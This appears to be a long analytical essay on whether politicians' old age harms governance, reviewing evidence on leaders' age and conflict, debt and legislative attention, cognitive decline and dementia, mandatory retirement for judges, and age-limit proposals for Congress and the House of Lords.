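In the Amazon, by contrast, Dahis and colleagues found that electing an older candidate raised yearly forest clearing when they counted only those of 65 or over as old. The estimated increases were 0.48 and 0.65 percentage points in two versions of the analysis. Either would roughly double the rate, which averaged about 0.6% in the comparison groups. Only the larger estimate was significant at the usual 5% level, and it came from fewer than 300 yearly observations. When they defined old candidates as the oldest quarter, fifth or 15% instead,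 the estimates ranged from a fall of 0.30 points to a rise of 0.36. The result for candidates of 65 or over is worth testing with more elections, but most of those mayors were probably much closer to 65 than to 80.

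## The records of national leaders and legislators

National leaders and senior legislators are often closer than mayors to the ages an upper limit would affect, and they decide on wars and national debts. But their records are harder to interpret than mayors' records because a country has only one leader at a time, many old leaders are autocrats who have ruled for decades, and most legislators vote with their party.

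### War under older and younger leaders

*Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) examines militarized disputes from 1875 to 2002, in which one state threatened or used force against another. Older leaders were generally more likely both to start these disputes and to escalate them. Age mattered most in regimes between democracy and dictatorship. In personalist regimes, where one ruler holds most of the power, however, the relative risk of conflict fell as the ruler aged. Ganesh's "old men in a hurry" would therefore be easier to find among elected leaders than among personalist rulers, who have the most freedom to start a war.

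The data cover more than 100,000 pairs of states, but they contain less independent evidence than 100,000 separate cases would. Two hundred states form only 19,900 pairs, so the same pairs must appear in many different years. One leader who held office for ten years and had 100 possible opponents could account for 1,000 observations.

Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, point out that voters might also prefer an older candidate when war seems likely. Older leaders would then preside over more conflicts without having caused them. To avoid this problem, the researchers used a close-election design, like the studies of mayors, and looked at national elections between candidates of very different ages. When the older candidate narrowly won, the country was much less likely to engage in military conflict.

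For democracies, the newer study contradicts the older one and is more convincing, because comparing near ties removes much of the influence of the circumstances that bring older leaders to power. Dictators don't face close elections, so the newer study does not contradict the earlier finding about personalist regimes.

The effect was larger in presidential democracies where the president's party controlled the legislature, and in more consolidated democracies. Leaders in both have more freedom to act, which suggests that the effect came from their own character. But close national elections between candidates of very different ages are rare, so these subgroups are probably small. The older candidate might also tend to be the incumbent or to come from a particular party, and party could plausibly affect conflict too. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2019), in *Is There a War Party?*, had already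 used the same design to study the effect of party.

Bertoli and colleagues connect their result to research showing that aggression tends to decline through adult life, particularly in men. Crime falls steeply after adolescence and keeps falling into people's sixties and seventies. The stake argument would instead predict that younger leaders are more cautious about war, since they have longer to live with the damage.

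Bertoli and colleagues give the example of Franz Josef, the emperor of Austria. At 23 he broke with Russia during the Crimean War, against the advice of the 80-year-old statesman Metternich. They say this decision led to the rivalry in the Balkans that drew him into the First World War. If they are right, he chose badly even though he had a very large stake in the choice and would live to suffer for it. But he was 83 when he declared war on Serbia, so he is also an example of an old ruler who started a disastrous war. The researchers mention young conquerors too, such as Alexander the Great and Napoleon, but such a list proves little without a count of the young rulers who stayed at peace.

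### Dictators who grow old in office

Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. So few of the candidates in Bertoli and colleagues' close elections can have been in their eighties. Nyrup attributes the rise among dictators mainly to longer lives and better methods of staying in power. He finds less evidence that they are taking power later in life.

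Nyrup links older dictators to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict. It is hard to know how much of this is due to age. A dictator who seized power at 45 and is now 75 has also had thirty years to fill the courts and the army with loyal followers, and his country might be just as badly governed if he had seized power at 25 and were now 55.

In Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's model, economic growth slows as a dictator's time horizon shortens. They tested the model on dictators from 116 countries and report that the data support it. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries and between dictators, and for events that affected every country in a given year, such as a world recession.

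These adjustments rule out many other explanations. But a model that adjusts for both the year and the dictator, and so for his year of birth, can't detect a steady decline in growth as he ages, only a change of pace, such as growth falling faster after 70 than before. Even a late slowdown could come from time in power rather than age, because the two rise together.

Deaths in office provide a better test of whether leaders matter, because the timing of a death has little to do with the economy. Jones and Olken (2003), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found that countries' growth rates shifted after a leader died, particularly in autocracies, and that growth tended to improve substantially after an autocrat's death. But an old autocrat's successor is usually both younger and new to power, so the improvement doesn't show which of these helped.

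Magni Berton and Panel, in *Alternation through Death*, studied 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that dictators, but not elected leaders, faced fewer violent rebellions as they aged. They suggest that opponents of an old dictator can wait for him to die, much as an opposition party waits for the next election. If so, a leader's short remaining life can make other people more patient.

### Older parliaments and public debt

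The preprint *The Age of Legislators and Public Debt* reports that rich democracies borrow more when their legislators are older. A 2.1-year rise in legislators' average age was associated with an increase in public debt of 2.4 percentage points of GDP on one measure and 3.1 on another. At that rate, the ten-year age gap between US representatives and British MPs would correspond to a difference in debt of roughly 11 to 15 percentage points of GDP.

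The estimate isn't absurdly large, since a deficit 0.3 points bigger every year would add 3 points in a decade. But national averages can't show that the older members were the ones who voted to borrow. The preprint's explanation is that older legislators give less weight to future costs. A model built on that assumption produces results like the real ones, which shows that the explanation is possible, but other models might fit as well. The studies of mayors also found conflicting results on whether younger mayors borrow more or less.

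*Is gerontocracy harmful for growth?* (Atella and Carbonari, 2017) makes a related argument using a model and a comparison of seven European countries. In the model, an impatient ruling class spends too little on public services that help the economy grow. An earlier version, *When elders rule*, applies this to education and attributes most of the harm to the elite's shorter remaining life. That result holds only if members of the elite, like the selfish official in the worked example, don't care about later generations. Seven countries are too few to show how common such officials are.

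### Speeches and bills

Records of individual legislators avoid the problem of national averages. In *Legislators talk less about the future as they age*, Hanretty and colleagues (2025) examined several decades of debates in the Australian Senate and the lower houses of Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom. The British debates alone contain 709 million words. The researchers sorted a sample of sentences by hand into those about the past, present and future, then trained a computer program to sort the rest.

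Legislators' talk of the future declined slowly between ages 50 and 65 and faster after that, in all four chambers. Hanretty and colleagues adjusted for party, whether a member's party was in government, the period, and when each member entered parliament. The last two together largely account for length of service. A steady difference between generations could still look like an effect of age, but it wouldn't easily explain why the decline speeds up after 65, because many generations passed that age over several decades.

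Speeches in the House of Commons are the most direct evidence that politicians' attention to the future shrinks late in life, although the change is modest. The political scientist Philip Cowley, in PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now*, puts the largest gap between the oldest and youngest members' talk of the future at about five percentage points and doubts that it matters much. I would take it a little more seriously than he does, since only 13% of sentences in the Commons since the 1940s have been about the future. Older MPs weren't reminiscing more instead, as talk of the past levelled off at about age 45.

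However, a sentence about the future may concern next week's timetable, and a member can vote for a reservoir without giving a speech about it. Cowley also cites research in which the British public took "long term" to mean five to ten years. Most 70-year-old MPs can expect to live that long, so even sincere talk about the long term may not cover the period that the stake argument is about.

Debus and Himmelrath (2022), in *Advocates of climate action?*, found that younger members of the German Bundestag gave more speeches in climate debates between 2013 and 2021 than older members did. Party groups help decide who speaks, and they may prefer to have younger members speak on climate. The difference therefore doesn't prove that older members care less about climate or vote differently on it.

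Bills show more about how members choose to spend their time. In *Lawmaker Age, Issue Salience, and Descriptive Representation in Congress*, Curry and Haydon (2015) examined all 13,600 bills that members of the US House introduced between 2005 and 2008. They classed 463 as "senior bills", which mainly concern older people and cover matters such as housing or Medicare, the public health insurance for the elderly. Overall, a sponsor's age made no difference to whether a bill was a senior bill.

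A member's age did matter when Curry and Haydon looked only at subjects that got little coverage in the New York Times. They say a 62-year-old was 67% more likely than a 48-year-old to introduce a senior bill on one of these subjects, although the coefficient they report implies about 50%. Only 131 of the 6,575 bills on such subjects were senior bills, so the difference is less than one bill in a hundred. On well-covered subjects, the share of people over 65 in the member's district mattered instead. This supports Van Parijs's argument that replacing old politicians will change little on issues where old voters pay attention.

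The division into well-covered and neglected subjects is questionable. Curry and Haydon counted articles about broad policy areas, which put Social Security, the public pension, among the neglected subjects. Yet they note that a former Speaker of the House called it the "third rail of politics", meaning that touching it is politically fatal. They also didn't adjust for years in office, so some of the difference may come from experience.

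Sponsoring a bill against elder abuse doesn't mean neglecting the future. In a later summary of their work, Haydon and Curry warn that attention to the old may come at the expense of the young, but they decline to say whether a more representative Congress would be better. Curry also told Roll Call that some of the most productive recent Congresses were among the oldest.

### How party can create or hide an age gap

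Maine's two senators voted very differently on the environment in 2025. The League of Conservation Voters (2026), an environmental group that scores members of Congress on selected votes, gave Angus King 88% and Susan Collins 31%. King, then 81, is almost nine years older than Collins, but party is a much likelier explanation for the gap than age. King is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Collins is a Republican. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, found that party's influence on these scores had grown continuously since the late 1970s.

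A rough calculation shows how party can distort a comparison by age. In 2016 the average Republican senator scored 14% and the average Democrat 96%, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*. The table assigns each senator in January 2025 their party's 2016 average, using the numbers of senators in each generation from Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* (2025) and counting independents as Democrats.

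| Generation | Born | Republicans | Democrats | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 1928–1945 | 3 | 3 | 55% |
| Baby Boom | 1946–1964 | 31 | 29 | 54% |
| Generation X | 1965–1980 | 15 | 13 | 52% |
| Millennial | 1981–1996 | 3 | 2 | 47% |

In this example, age has no effect on anyone's vote. The youngest senators appear the least pro-environment, eight points behind the oldest, only because the five Millennials include one extra Republican. Comparing senators only within their own party removes the gap.

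Party differences can also hide a real age gap. If Millennials in both parties voted five points greener than older colleagues in the same party, their average would rise to 52%, still below the 55% of the oldest senators. Adjusting for party would reveal the gap, but it can also remove part of a real generational effect, because a person's generation may have influenced which party they joined.

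### Safe seats and long service

Length of service is harder to separate from age because members of Congress rarely lose re-election. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 98% of incumbents won in 2022. *An emotional climate*, a study of how legislators talk about climate change, cites research suggesting that personal background influences politicians most early in their careers. A young member's interest in climate or child care may therefore fade with years in office, even if aging itself has no effect.

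Replacing leaders may help regardless of their age. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet 2022) uses close national elections since 1945 to compare countries where the incumbent leader or party lost with countries where they won. Countries did better after a change, and differences between challengers and incumbents did not explain the improvement. An age limit would also force changes, but it might not bring the same benefit, because a party could replace its 80-year-old incumbent with a 55-year-old ally and stay in power.

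## Ageing, ability and the forced retirement of judges

Officials who care a great deal about the next fifty years may still make bad decisions about them because they can no longer follow the evidence. This argument for an age limit is based on officials' ability rather than their stake in the future. It depends on how ageing affects the mind and whether institutions work better after their oldest members leave.

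### What fades and what lasts

Psychologists often divide mental abilities into fluid and crystallized. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes fluid abilities as those that depend on processing, including speed, memory and abstract reasoning, and crystallized abilities as acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, history and expertise in a field. A senator reading an unfamiliar report on bank regulation needs fluid abilities to follow the argument and crystallized abilities to notice that bankers made similar claims before the last crisis.

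Fluid abilities decline earlier and faster. The Lothian Birth Cohort 1936, a Scottish study, repeatedly tests the same people as they age. The table shows total declines over twelve years, calculated from the yearly rates in *Predictors of longitudinal cognitive ageing from age 70 to 82*. Each row gives a range because the study used several tests of each ability.

| Ability | Decline from 70 to 82, in standard deviations | The same on an IQ scale |
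|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | 0.9 to 1.4 | 13 to 22 points |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | 0.5 to 0.7 | 7 to 10 points |
| Memory | 0.3 to 0.5 | 5 to 7 points |
| Verbal ability | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 2 points |

Researchers disagree about when cognitive decline begins. For *Age and cognitive skills*, Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025) retested a large sample of German adults after three and a half years. Average skills rose into the forties, after which literacy fell slightly and numeracy fell more. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which combined three studies with 14,389 adults, found that attention and language began to decline in the early thirties, but found no clear decline in memory until after 50.

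Estimates of how fast cognition declines also differ. *Age-related cognitive decline and associations with sex, education and apolipoprotein E genotype* pooled studies from several parts of the world and found that processing speed fell by 0.26 standard deviations a decade, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 in the Scottish group. The rate varied widely between studies, but decline generally sped up with age.

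People of the same age differ a great deal too. *Association between abdominal obesity and cognitive decline* reports that, over ten years, cognition stayed stable in 47.9% of the middle-aged and older Chinese adults studied, declined rapidly in 11.0% and declined slowly in the rest.

A person's starting ability also matters. *Cerebral small vessel disease burden and longitudinal cognitive decline* reports that general ability in the Scottish group fell by just under two IQ points a year between ages 73 and 82. Someone with an IQ of 130 at 73 who declined at that rate would have about 112 at 82, still higher than roughly four in five of the group scored at 73. A very able senator can therefore be much less sharp at 82 than when first elected and still be sharper than many younger people.

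Today's old people also do better on these tests than earlier generations did at the same age. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) examined nearly a million survey observations of people aged 50 to 90 in 41 countries and found that, on average, a 70-year-old in 2022 had the same cognitive ability as a 53-year-old in 2000. Some of this large improvement may come from better schooling or more practice with tests, but it is still a reason not to judge today's 75-year-olds by how earlier generations aged.

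### Dementia at 65, 75 and 85

Illness threatens an official's work more than ordinary slowing does. For *Estimating the Prevalence of Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment in the US*, Manly, Jones and colleagues (2022) assessed a representative sample of 3,496 Americans aged 65 and over. Most took an hour of tests, and in most cases a relative or friend also answered questions about them. The researchers classed people as having dementia if they scored far below expectations in at least two areas and the relative or friend reported trouble with everyday life. Mild cognitive impairment is a weakness that does not meet these criteria.

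| Age | Dementia | Mild cognitive impairment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 3% | 22% | 75% |
| 70–74 | 4% | 20% | 76% |
| 75–79 | 9% | 21% | 70% |
| 80–84 | 18% | 25% | 57% |
| 85–89 | 26% | 22% | 52% |
| 90 and over | 35% | 27% | 38% |

Between people's early seventies and early eighties, the share with dementia doubles about every five years. The share with mild impairment barely rises, probably because Manly and colleagues compared each person's scores with those of healthier people of the same age and education. So an 85-year-old who counts as unimpaired may still be much slower than they were at 65.

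If the 24 members of Congress aged 80 or older were typical of Americans their age, about five of them would have dementia. The true number is probably lower, because people who are visibly ill are less likely to run and win. But a college degree may give officials little protection beyond that of a high school education. After adjusting for age, Manly and colleagues found dementia in 9% of college graduates, the same share as among people who had only finished high school. Early dementia may also be easier to miss in senators, because their staff write their speeches and prepare their votes.

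Dementia at any given age is becoming less common. Dou, Lenzen and colleagues estimate in *Generational Differences in Age-Specific Dementia Prevalence Rates* (2025) that 25.1% of Americans born between 1890 and 1913 had dementia at ages 81 to 85, compared with 15.5% of those born between 1939 and 1943. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because only the oldest of the later group had turned 81 by the last survey, in 2020–21. But rates also fell across the generations in between, so an age limit that suited politicians born in 1910 may be too strict for those born in 1960.

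For officials who serve for life, the risk of ever developing dementia matters more than the rate at any one age. *Lifetime risk of incident dementia and incident mild cognitive impairment* suggests that nearly half of older adults will develop it eventually. A federal judge whose abilities are failing faces no regular election or reappointment, unlike a senator, whom voters can replace every six years.

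### The argument from experience

Because knowledge lasts longer than mental speed as people age, old officials might make up for slower thinking with better judgement. Erica Benner, who writes on political thought, argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *The age of gerontocracy is nothing new* that people who have lived longer have seen more of how others behave, which makes them likelier to realise that a decision that looks good now may cause trouble later. If she is right, an 80-year-old might see the long-term harms of a policy more clearly than a 40-year-old, despite having less to lose from them.

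Benner draws her evidence mostly from Greek and Roman writers. In Thucydides, the older Nicias tries and fails to stop Alcibiades from breaking the peace between Athens and Sparta. Livy contrasts the cautious Fabius Maximus with the young Scipio. This example does little to help her case, since Scipio took the war to Africa over Fabius's objections and won it. Benner also cites foolish old rulers, such as Creon in Sophocles' *Antigone*, whose stubbornness leads to the deaths of his son and niece.

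She also asks what happens when older people face a problem they haven't met before. A senator who remembers the inflation of the 1970s may well have something to teach younger colleagues about it, but would have to learn about artificial intelligence, one of Benner's own examples, with the fluid abilities that fade first.

Modern evidence on experience is indirect. *Worried about turning 60?* (Gignac, 2025) reports that overall psychological functioning peaks between 55 and 60 for many people. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy*, Gignac's index counts experience-based capacities such as financial literacy and moral reasoning alongside mental ability. The peak would presumably come earlier if the index gave more weight to speed, and later if it gave more to knowledge. PsyPost's *When do humans reach their psychological peak?* notes that the index also relies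 heavily on studies that compared people of different ages at a single point in time, mostly in Western countries. Taken at face value, the index favours the newcomers in their fifties who would replace the oldest members of Congress.

Research on ordinary jobs is more favourable to older workers. *Job Crafting* notes that past studies have found no significant tendency for performance to fall with age, perhaps because knowledge makes up for lost speed or because older workers try harder. But most people have retired by 75, and those who were struggling probably left first, so this research can't show how well the average 80-year-old would do in a demanding post.

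None of these studies tested whether old people are better at foreseeing the effects of a policy. To find out, researchers would have to record what older and younger officials predicted and compare it with what happened twenty years later.

### Judges who had to retire

Many American states have introduced mandatory retirement for judges. Because judges leave a written record of their work, researchers can study what happens when a court has to part with its oldest members. Ash and MacLeod (2024), in *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of US State Supreme Courts*, used these reforms as a natural experiment, a real-world change that resembles one a researcher might have arranged.

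State supreme courts make the final decision on most questions of state law. In 1947, 17 states made their supreme court judges retire at a set age. By 1994, another 14 had introduced limits of 70, 72 or 75, according to a 2022 manuscript by Ash and MacLeod, although one of its tables lists 15 reforms and another counts 16. Its data cover 1,558 judges and about 405,000 signed lead opinions (the main written explanations of a court's decisions) from 1947 to 1994, and citations to those opinions up to 2012.

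The main measure is the number of times later judges cited with approval the opinions a court wrote in a given year. A court can raise this number by writing more opinions or more useful ones. Judges in a common-law system decide new cases partly by reference to old ones, so they tend to cite the opinions that help them.

Ash and MacLeod estimated the effect by comparing each court's citations in the eight years before a reform with those in the eight years after, adjusting for the trend in other states. Suppose, for illustration, that a court's opinions earned 1,000 citations a year before the reform and 1,400 a year after it, while citations to other states' courts rose from 1,000 to 1,100. The national trend would account for a 10% rise, and the remaining rise of about 27% (1.40 ÷ 1.10 = 1.27) would be the estimated effect of the reform.

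This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if the reforming courts would have followed the same trend as the others without the reforms. Ash and MacLeod found no significant difference between the two groups' trends before the reforms. They acknowledge that the timing of a reform may not be random. For example, a legislature might act after unpopular rulings.

The central estimate, converted from logarithms, is a 28% rise in citations, with a margin of error from about 5% to 55%. Other versions of the analysis give between 20% and 39%. The American Economic Association's *Age limits for judges*, a summary of the published article, gives 25 to 30%. Citations from courts in other states, which don't have to follow these rulings, rose by about 23%, so the gain doesn't come only from local judges citing rulings that bind them.

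It is less clear whether the courts wrote more opinions or better ones. In the version of the analysis that produced the central estimate, the number of opinions rose by 3%, which could easily be chance, while citations per opinion rose by 17%. With more adjustments for how the courts had differed in 1947, the number of opinions rose by a statistically significant 11%, but the 16% rise in citations per opinion was no longer significant. The total number of words judges wrote hardly changed in either version Ash and MacLeod report.

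### Why the courts improved so much

The simplest explanation is that younger judges do better work. After the reforms, judges were three to four years younger on average. Ash and MacLeod also compared judges of different ages on the same court in the same year, and found that each additional year of age was associated with slightly under 1% fewer citations. Citations peaked at about age 48, while the median judge was 61.

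Ash and MacLeod found that length of service made no significant difference to citations among judges of the same age. This counts against the argument from experience, at least for work that other judges can assess.

But the change in age predicts a much smaller improvement than the courts' estimated gain of 28%. A four-year fall in age, at 1% a year, would give a gain of 4%. A more generous calculation, which uses the five-year fall among the oldest judges and the steeper decline of 1.6% a year at those ages, gives 8%.

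Ash and MacLeod put the lower end of the margin of error at about 10%, just above the predicted 8%. Based on the standard error in their table, it is nearer 5%, and it is below 10% in five of the six versions of the main analysis. Chance could therefore account for the whole gap between the predicted and estimated gains, although the best estimate is still that the courts improved by more than younger judges alone would explain.

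One possible reason is selective departure, with better judges more likely to stay on. In some states, a chief justice can invite retired judges back for part of the work, and will presumably invite the best. Even without mandatory retirement, judges who stayed on the bench to a later age tended to earn more citations than colleagues who left earlier, and this tendency was somewhat stronger under mandatory retirement. However, the effect of the reforms was not noticeably different in states with formal policies for bringing judges back, although one might expect a difference if selective departure were the main reason.

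The other possibility is that older judges held their colleagues back. Ash and MacLeod compared the same judges before and after a reform and found that citations to their work rose by about 19%. Before the reform, younger judges may have been doing some of their older colleagues' work, or the court may have divided opinions equally and worked at the pace of its slowest member.

If judges divide their work equally, one slow judge could greatly reduce a court's output. On a court of seven, for example, six judges might each be able to write 26 opinions a year and the seventh only 20. If everyone must write the same number, the court produces 140. Replacing the slowest judge with someone who can also write 26 raises the total to 182, a gain of 30%. But the real courts' output of opinions rose by only 3 to 11%, so a shared pace can explain only part of the rise in citations.

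Both explanations are plausible, but Ash and MacLeod did not observe either directly. The year-by-year estimates for judges who stayed were also not statistically significant when taken together. A state that introduces mandatory retirement may be modernising its courts in other ways, such as hiring better clerks, which would help the remaining judges whether or not their older colleagues had been a burden. Ash and MacLeod adjusted for court spending and for how states choose judges, but they could not separate a judge's work from that of the judge's clerks.

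### From the bench to Congress

A legislator's work is harder to count than a judge's opinions. A senator may spend a year on a single compromise, or do the most good by stopping a bad bill, and neither would show up in a count of bills passed. A similar study of Congress would first need a measure of good legislative work that both parties accepted.

Even for judges, citations measure influence rather than wisdom. A decision that misreads the law will be cited often if later courts follow it for thirty years. After allowing for each court's own trend, Ash and MacLeod found that the US Supreme Court overruled the reformed courts about as often as before, so there is no clear sign that the courts' decisions became more correct.

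Ash and MacLeod also report that citations made more than ten years after an opinion rose by about 37%, which they take as evidence of longer-term influence. But they estimate almost the same rise for citations within ten years, and it's hard to see how both could rise by 37% when total citations rose by 28%.

The study does not measure how far ahead the judges looked. The new judges could expect to live longer than the ones they replaced, but more energy and quicker reading would be enough to explain the extra citations. A court could also become more productive while caring less about the distant future. The results therefore support the argument from ability, but they are not evidence either way on whether old officials neglect what they won't live to see.

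Elections are a less important difference between judges and legislators than they may seem. The judges in the study had little chance of losing their posts, and members of Congress rarely lose theirs. Voters can remove a failing senator, but they may not know about a decline that colleagues and staff see every day.

The effect on colleagues probably applies less well to Congress. Members don't divide their work into equal shares, so a slow junior member does little to slow the others. A committee chair who can't keep up is more like the slowest judge on the court, because other members' bills have to wait. Removing old chairs might therefore bring some of the same benefit, but removing old members with no special power probably wouldn't.

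A limit of 80 for Congress would also remove a much smaller share of members. Before the reforms, about a fifth of judges were older than the new retirement age, whereas fewer than one in twenty members of Congress are 80 or older. A retired judge can sometimes return part-time if the chief justice still values their work, but a senator forced out at 80 would have no similar way to return.

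## Age limits in law, in proposals and in opinion polls

Most American states make their judges retire at a set age, but no upper age limit applies to the president, members of Congress or federal judges. About four in five Americans tell pollsters they want one for Congress. That would almost certainly require a constitutional amendment, which usually starts with a vote in Congress, whose members' own careers the limit would shorten.

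### Where limits already apply

As of March 2022, 31 states and the District of Columbia had a retirement age for judges, according to Ballotpedia's *Mandatory retirement*. Seventeen states set it at 70 for most judges, four at 72, one at 73 and eight at 75. Vermont's is 90. Several states let judges who reach the age finish their terms, so some leave years after reaching it. Arkansas and North Dakota have no fixed retirement age, but an Arkansas judge who seeks re-election after 70 loses the retirement benefits already earned, as does a North Dakota judge who hasn't applied to retire before turning 73.

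State supreme courts seem to have worked better after mandatory retirement ages took effect, yet state officials have often tried to loosen these rules, and voters have mostly refused. According to Ballotpedia's *Age limits for officials ballot measures*, voters in Ohio, New York, Hawaii, Louisiana, Oregon, Wyoming, Texas and New Hampshire rejected proposals to raise or abolish the retirement age between 2011 and 2024. In Hawaii, the governor and nearly every legislator had backed raising the age from 70 to 80.

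Pennsylvania's voters raised the mandatory retirement age for judges from 70 to 75 in 2016. But the ballot question asked only whether judges should have to retire at 75, and a voter who didn't know the existing age could have thought this was a new limit. Florida's voters approved a change to their state's retirement age for judges in 2018, as part of a measure that also dealt with crime victims' rights.

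Legislatures that don't need voters' consent have been less strict. In 2002 Vermonters let their legislature choose any retirement age of 70 or more, and a year later it chose 90. Wisconsin's judges had to retire at 70 from 1955 to 1978. A 1977 amendment left the legislature to set an age, but by 2022 it had not set one. A limit probably lasts longer if officials need voters' approval to change it.

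Some age limits also apply to unelected officials. In his 2025 column *It's time for age limits for members of Congress*, the elections analyst Nathan Gonzales points to Canada's appointed senators, who must retire at 75.

In 1965 the Catholic Church's Second Vatican Council asked elderly bishops who had become less able to serve to offer to resign, and a year later Pope Paul VI made this compulsory, according to the Catholic magazine America. Bishops now submit their resignations on their 75th birthdays, and the pope decides when to accept them. Paul VI later restricted voting for a new pope to cardinals under 80. Popes have no age limit, though Benedict XVI resigned at 85 because he felt he no longer had the strength.

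One objection to a fixed age limit is that it forces out people who can still do the job. The rule for bishops avoids this, since a pope can keep an able bishop of 76. The same discretion would be dangerous in a legislature, because a president who could decide which 75-year-old senators stayed would presumably keep his allies.

### A retirement age for the House of Lords

Most members of the House of Lords may sit for life. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised to make them retire at the end of the Parliament in which they turn 80. A Parliament can last five years, so a member who turned 80 just after an election could stay until almost 85, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a mandatory retirement age* (2026).

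In April 2026 the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Peers* (2026), that the government wanted a smaller House whose members contribute actively and better reflect the country. These reasons have little to do with members' stake in the future.

In December 2025 the House of Lords appointed a Retirement and Participation Committee to study the plan. Its remit included ways to bring in a retirement age without a new Act of Parliament. In July 2026 the committee recommended retiring members at 85 from 8 July 2029, then lowering the age one year at a time to 80, to avoid what it called a "cliff edge of departures".

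The official answer *Peers* (UK Parliament, 2026) gives the number of current members who would have to leave. The totals below are the sums of its figures for each party. They exclude bishops, who have their own retirement age, and do not account for members who die or retire early.

| Year beginning 8 July | Retirement age | Current members who would leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 85 | 147 |
| 2030 | 84 | 49 |
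| 2031 | 83 | 54 |
| 2032 | 82 | 49 |
| 2033 | 81 | 54 |

An immediate limit of 80 would remove 250 members on 8 July 2029, and others later as they turned 80. The phased version would take three years to remove 250 and would have removed 353 by July 2034, so phasing would mainly give more time to find replacements. Neither main party would lose many more members than the other. Under the immediate limit, Labour would lose 72 members, the Conservatives 63, and the crossbenchers, who belong to no party, 68.

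It's less clear that the change would make the House more active. Barber (2026) told the committee in *Written Evidence RAP0006* that members in their eighties attend 45% of the sittings open to them, compared with 44% for those in their sixties and 47% for those in their seventies. He also warned that faster turnover could make the House politically closer to the government of the day. An elected chamber doesn't face this problem in the same way, because voters fill its empty seats.

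In *Written Evidence (RAP0014)*, Ballinger objected that an age limit of about 80 for the House of Lords would cut short the service of people who can only join later in life. Senior judges, who can work until 75, and sitting MPs must leave those jobs before entering the Lords. One former MP who joined in 2024 would already have been too old under such a limit.

The Cabinet Office published its *Government Response to the Retirement and Participation Committee's Report* (2026) on 26 November. Under the committee's timetable, nobody would have to leave for another two and a half years, and a larger reform may replace the plan before then. Shortly before becoming prime minister, Andy Burnham said he wouldn't hold back on early changes to the Lords (Mahmood, *Andy Burnham says he won’t hold back on early changes*, 2026). He wanted to shrink the chamber and replace it with a senate based on the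 regions.

### Why states can retire judges but not senators

American states can make judges retire at a set age because federal law protects people less against unequal treatment by age than by race or sex. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), Missouri judges argued that mandatory retirement at 70 violated the federal law against age discrimination in employment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It held that Congress had not clearly applied the employment law to state judges, and that a state needs only a rational reason to treat people differently by age. The risk that judges' abilities will decline is such a reason, even though many judges over 70 are still capable.

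Later challenges in federal court have failed too. A Michigan judge, Michael Theile, argued in 2018 that longer lives had made the state's limit of 70 unnecessary. Ballotpedia reports that a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it did not think society had changed enough to justify overturning precedent. Federal courts had already dismissed a similar challenge from Pennsylvania. State courts can still decide differently, as the Illinois Supreme Court did in 2009 when it struck down the state's limit of 75.

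Congress is different because the US Constitution lists the qualifications for its members, including minimum ages. In *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Arkansas could not impose term limits on its members of Congress, because a state may not add to that list. The same reasoning applies to a maximum age. Jeremy Paul, a law professor quoted in Michigan Public's *A North Dakota ballot question could be a legal test case*, described the concern as states tinkering with the constitutional machinery after the framers had thought carefully about which qualifications to require.

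States can still set age limits for their own offices. In the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Joint Resolution 5* (2025), a legislator proposed asking voters to set a maximum age for statewide officials and state legislators.

North Dakota's voters went further in June 2024 and approved an age limit for Congress. Retire Congress North Dakota, the group behind the measure, had collected about 42,000 signatures, of which the state accepted 32,370. Its chair, Jared Hendrix, had earlier helped pass term limits for the state's governor and legislators.

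The measure bars anyone who could be 81 by 31 December of the year before their term ends. A senator elected in November 2026 would serve until January 2033, so the cutoff date would be 31 December 2032, and anyone who will be 75 or older at the end of 2026 could not run. House terms last only two years, so a House candidate could be up to 78 at the end of 2026. For the Senate, the measure works more like a limit of 75 on election day, although people usually describe it as a limit of 81.

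Paul called the proposal "flatly unconstitutional" before the vote and said it could take effect only if the Supreme Court overturned its precedent. The measure also would not soon bar any of the three people then representing the state in Congress. Senator John Hoeven, the oldest, had just turned 67. He would be 77 at the end of a term won in 2028, so the first election it would bar him from is in 2034.

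A national age limit for elected officials would probably need a constitutional amendment, as Pew Research Center (2023) notes. Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress can propose an amendment, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Thirty-four states can instead ask Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, but this has never happened. In either case, three-quarters of the states, or 38, must ratify the amendment.

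The only constitutional amendment passed in the last fifty years delays any pay rise that Congress votes itself until after the next election. Congress first sent it to the states in 1789, and it took effect in 1992 after a college student revived the idea in a paper. Gonzales takes some hope from this. But Congress had already approved that amendment's text, while supporters of an age limit still have to get theirs through both chambers.

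### What reformers are proposing

John James, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced an age-limit amendment in September 2023, according to LegiScan's *US HJR87* (2023). It would have barred anyone from being elected president, vice-president, senator or representative if they would be 75 or older at any point in the term, as Legilist's *HJRES 87* describes. The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

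In 2025, Gonzales suggested a simpler version as an example of how an amendment might work. It would bar anyone aged 70 or older from being sworn in. The table compares the oldest age at which someone could begin a term under each rule.

| Rule | Senate | House | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota: not 81 by the end of the term | 74 | 78 | not covered |
| James: not 75 at any time in the term | 68 | 72 | 70 |
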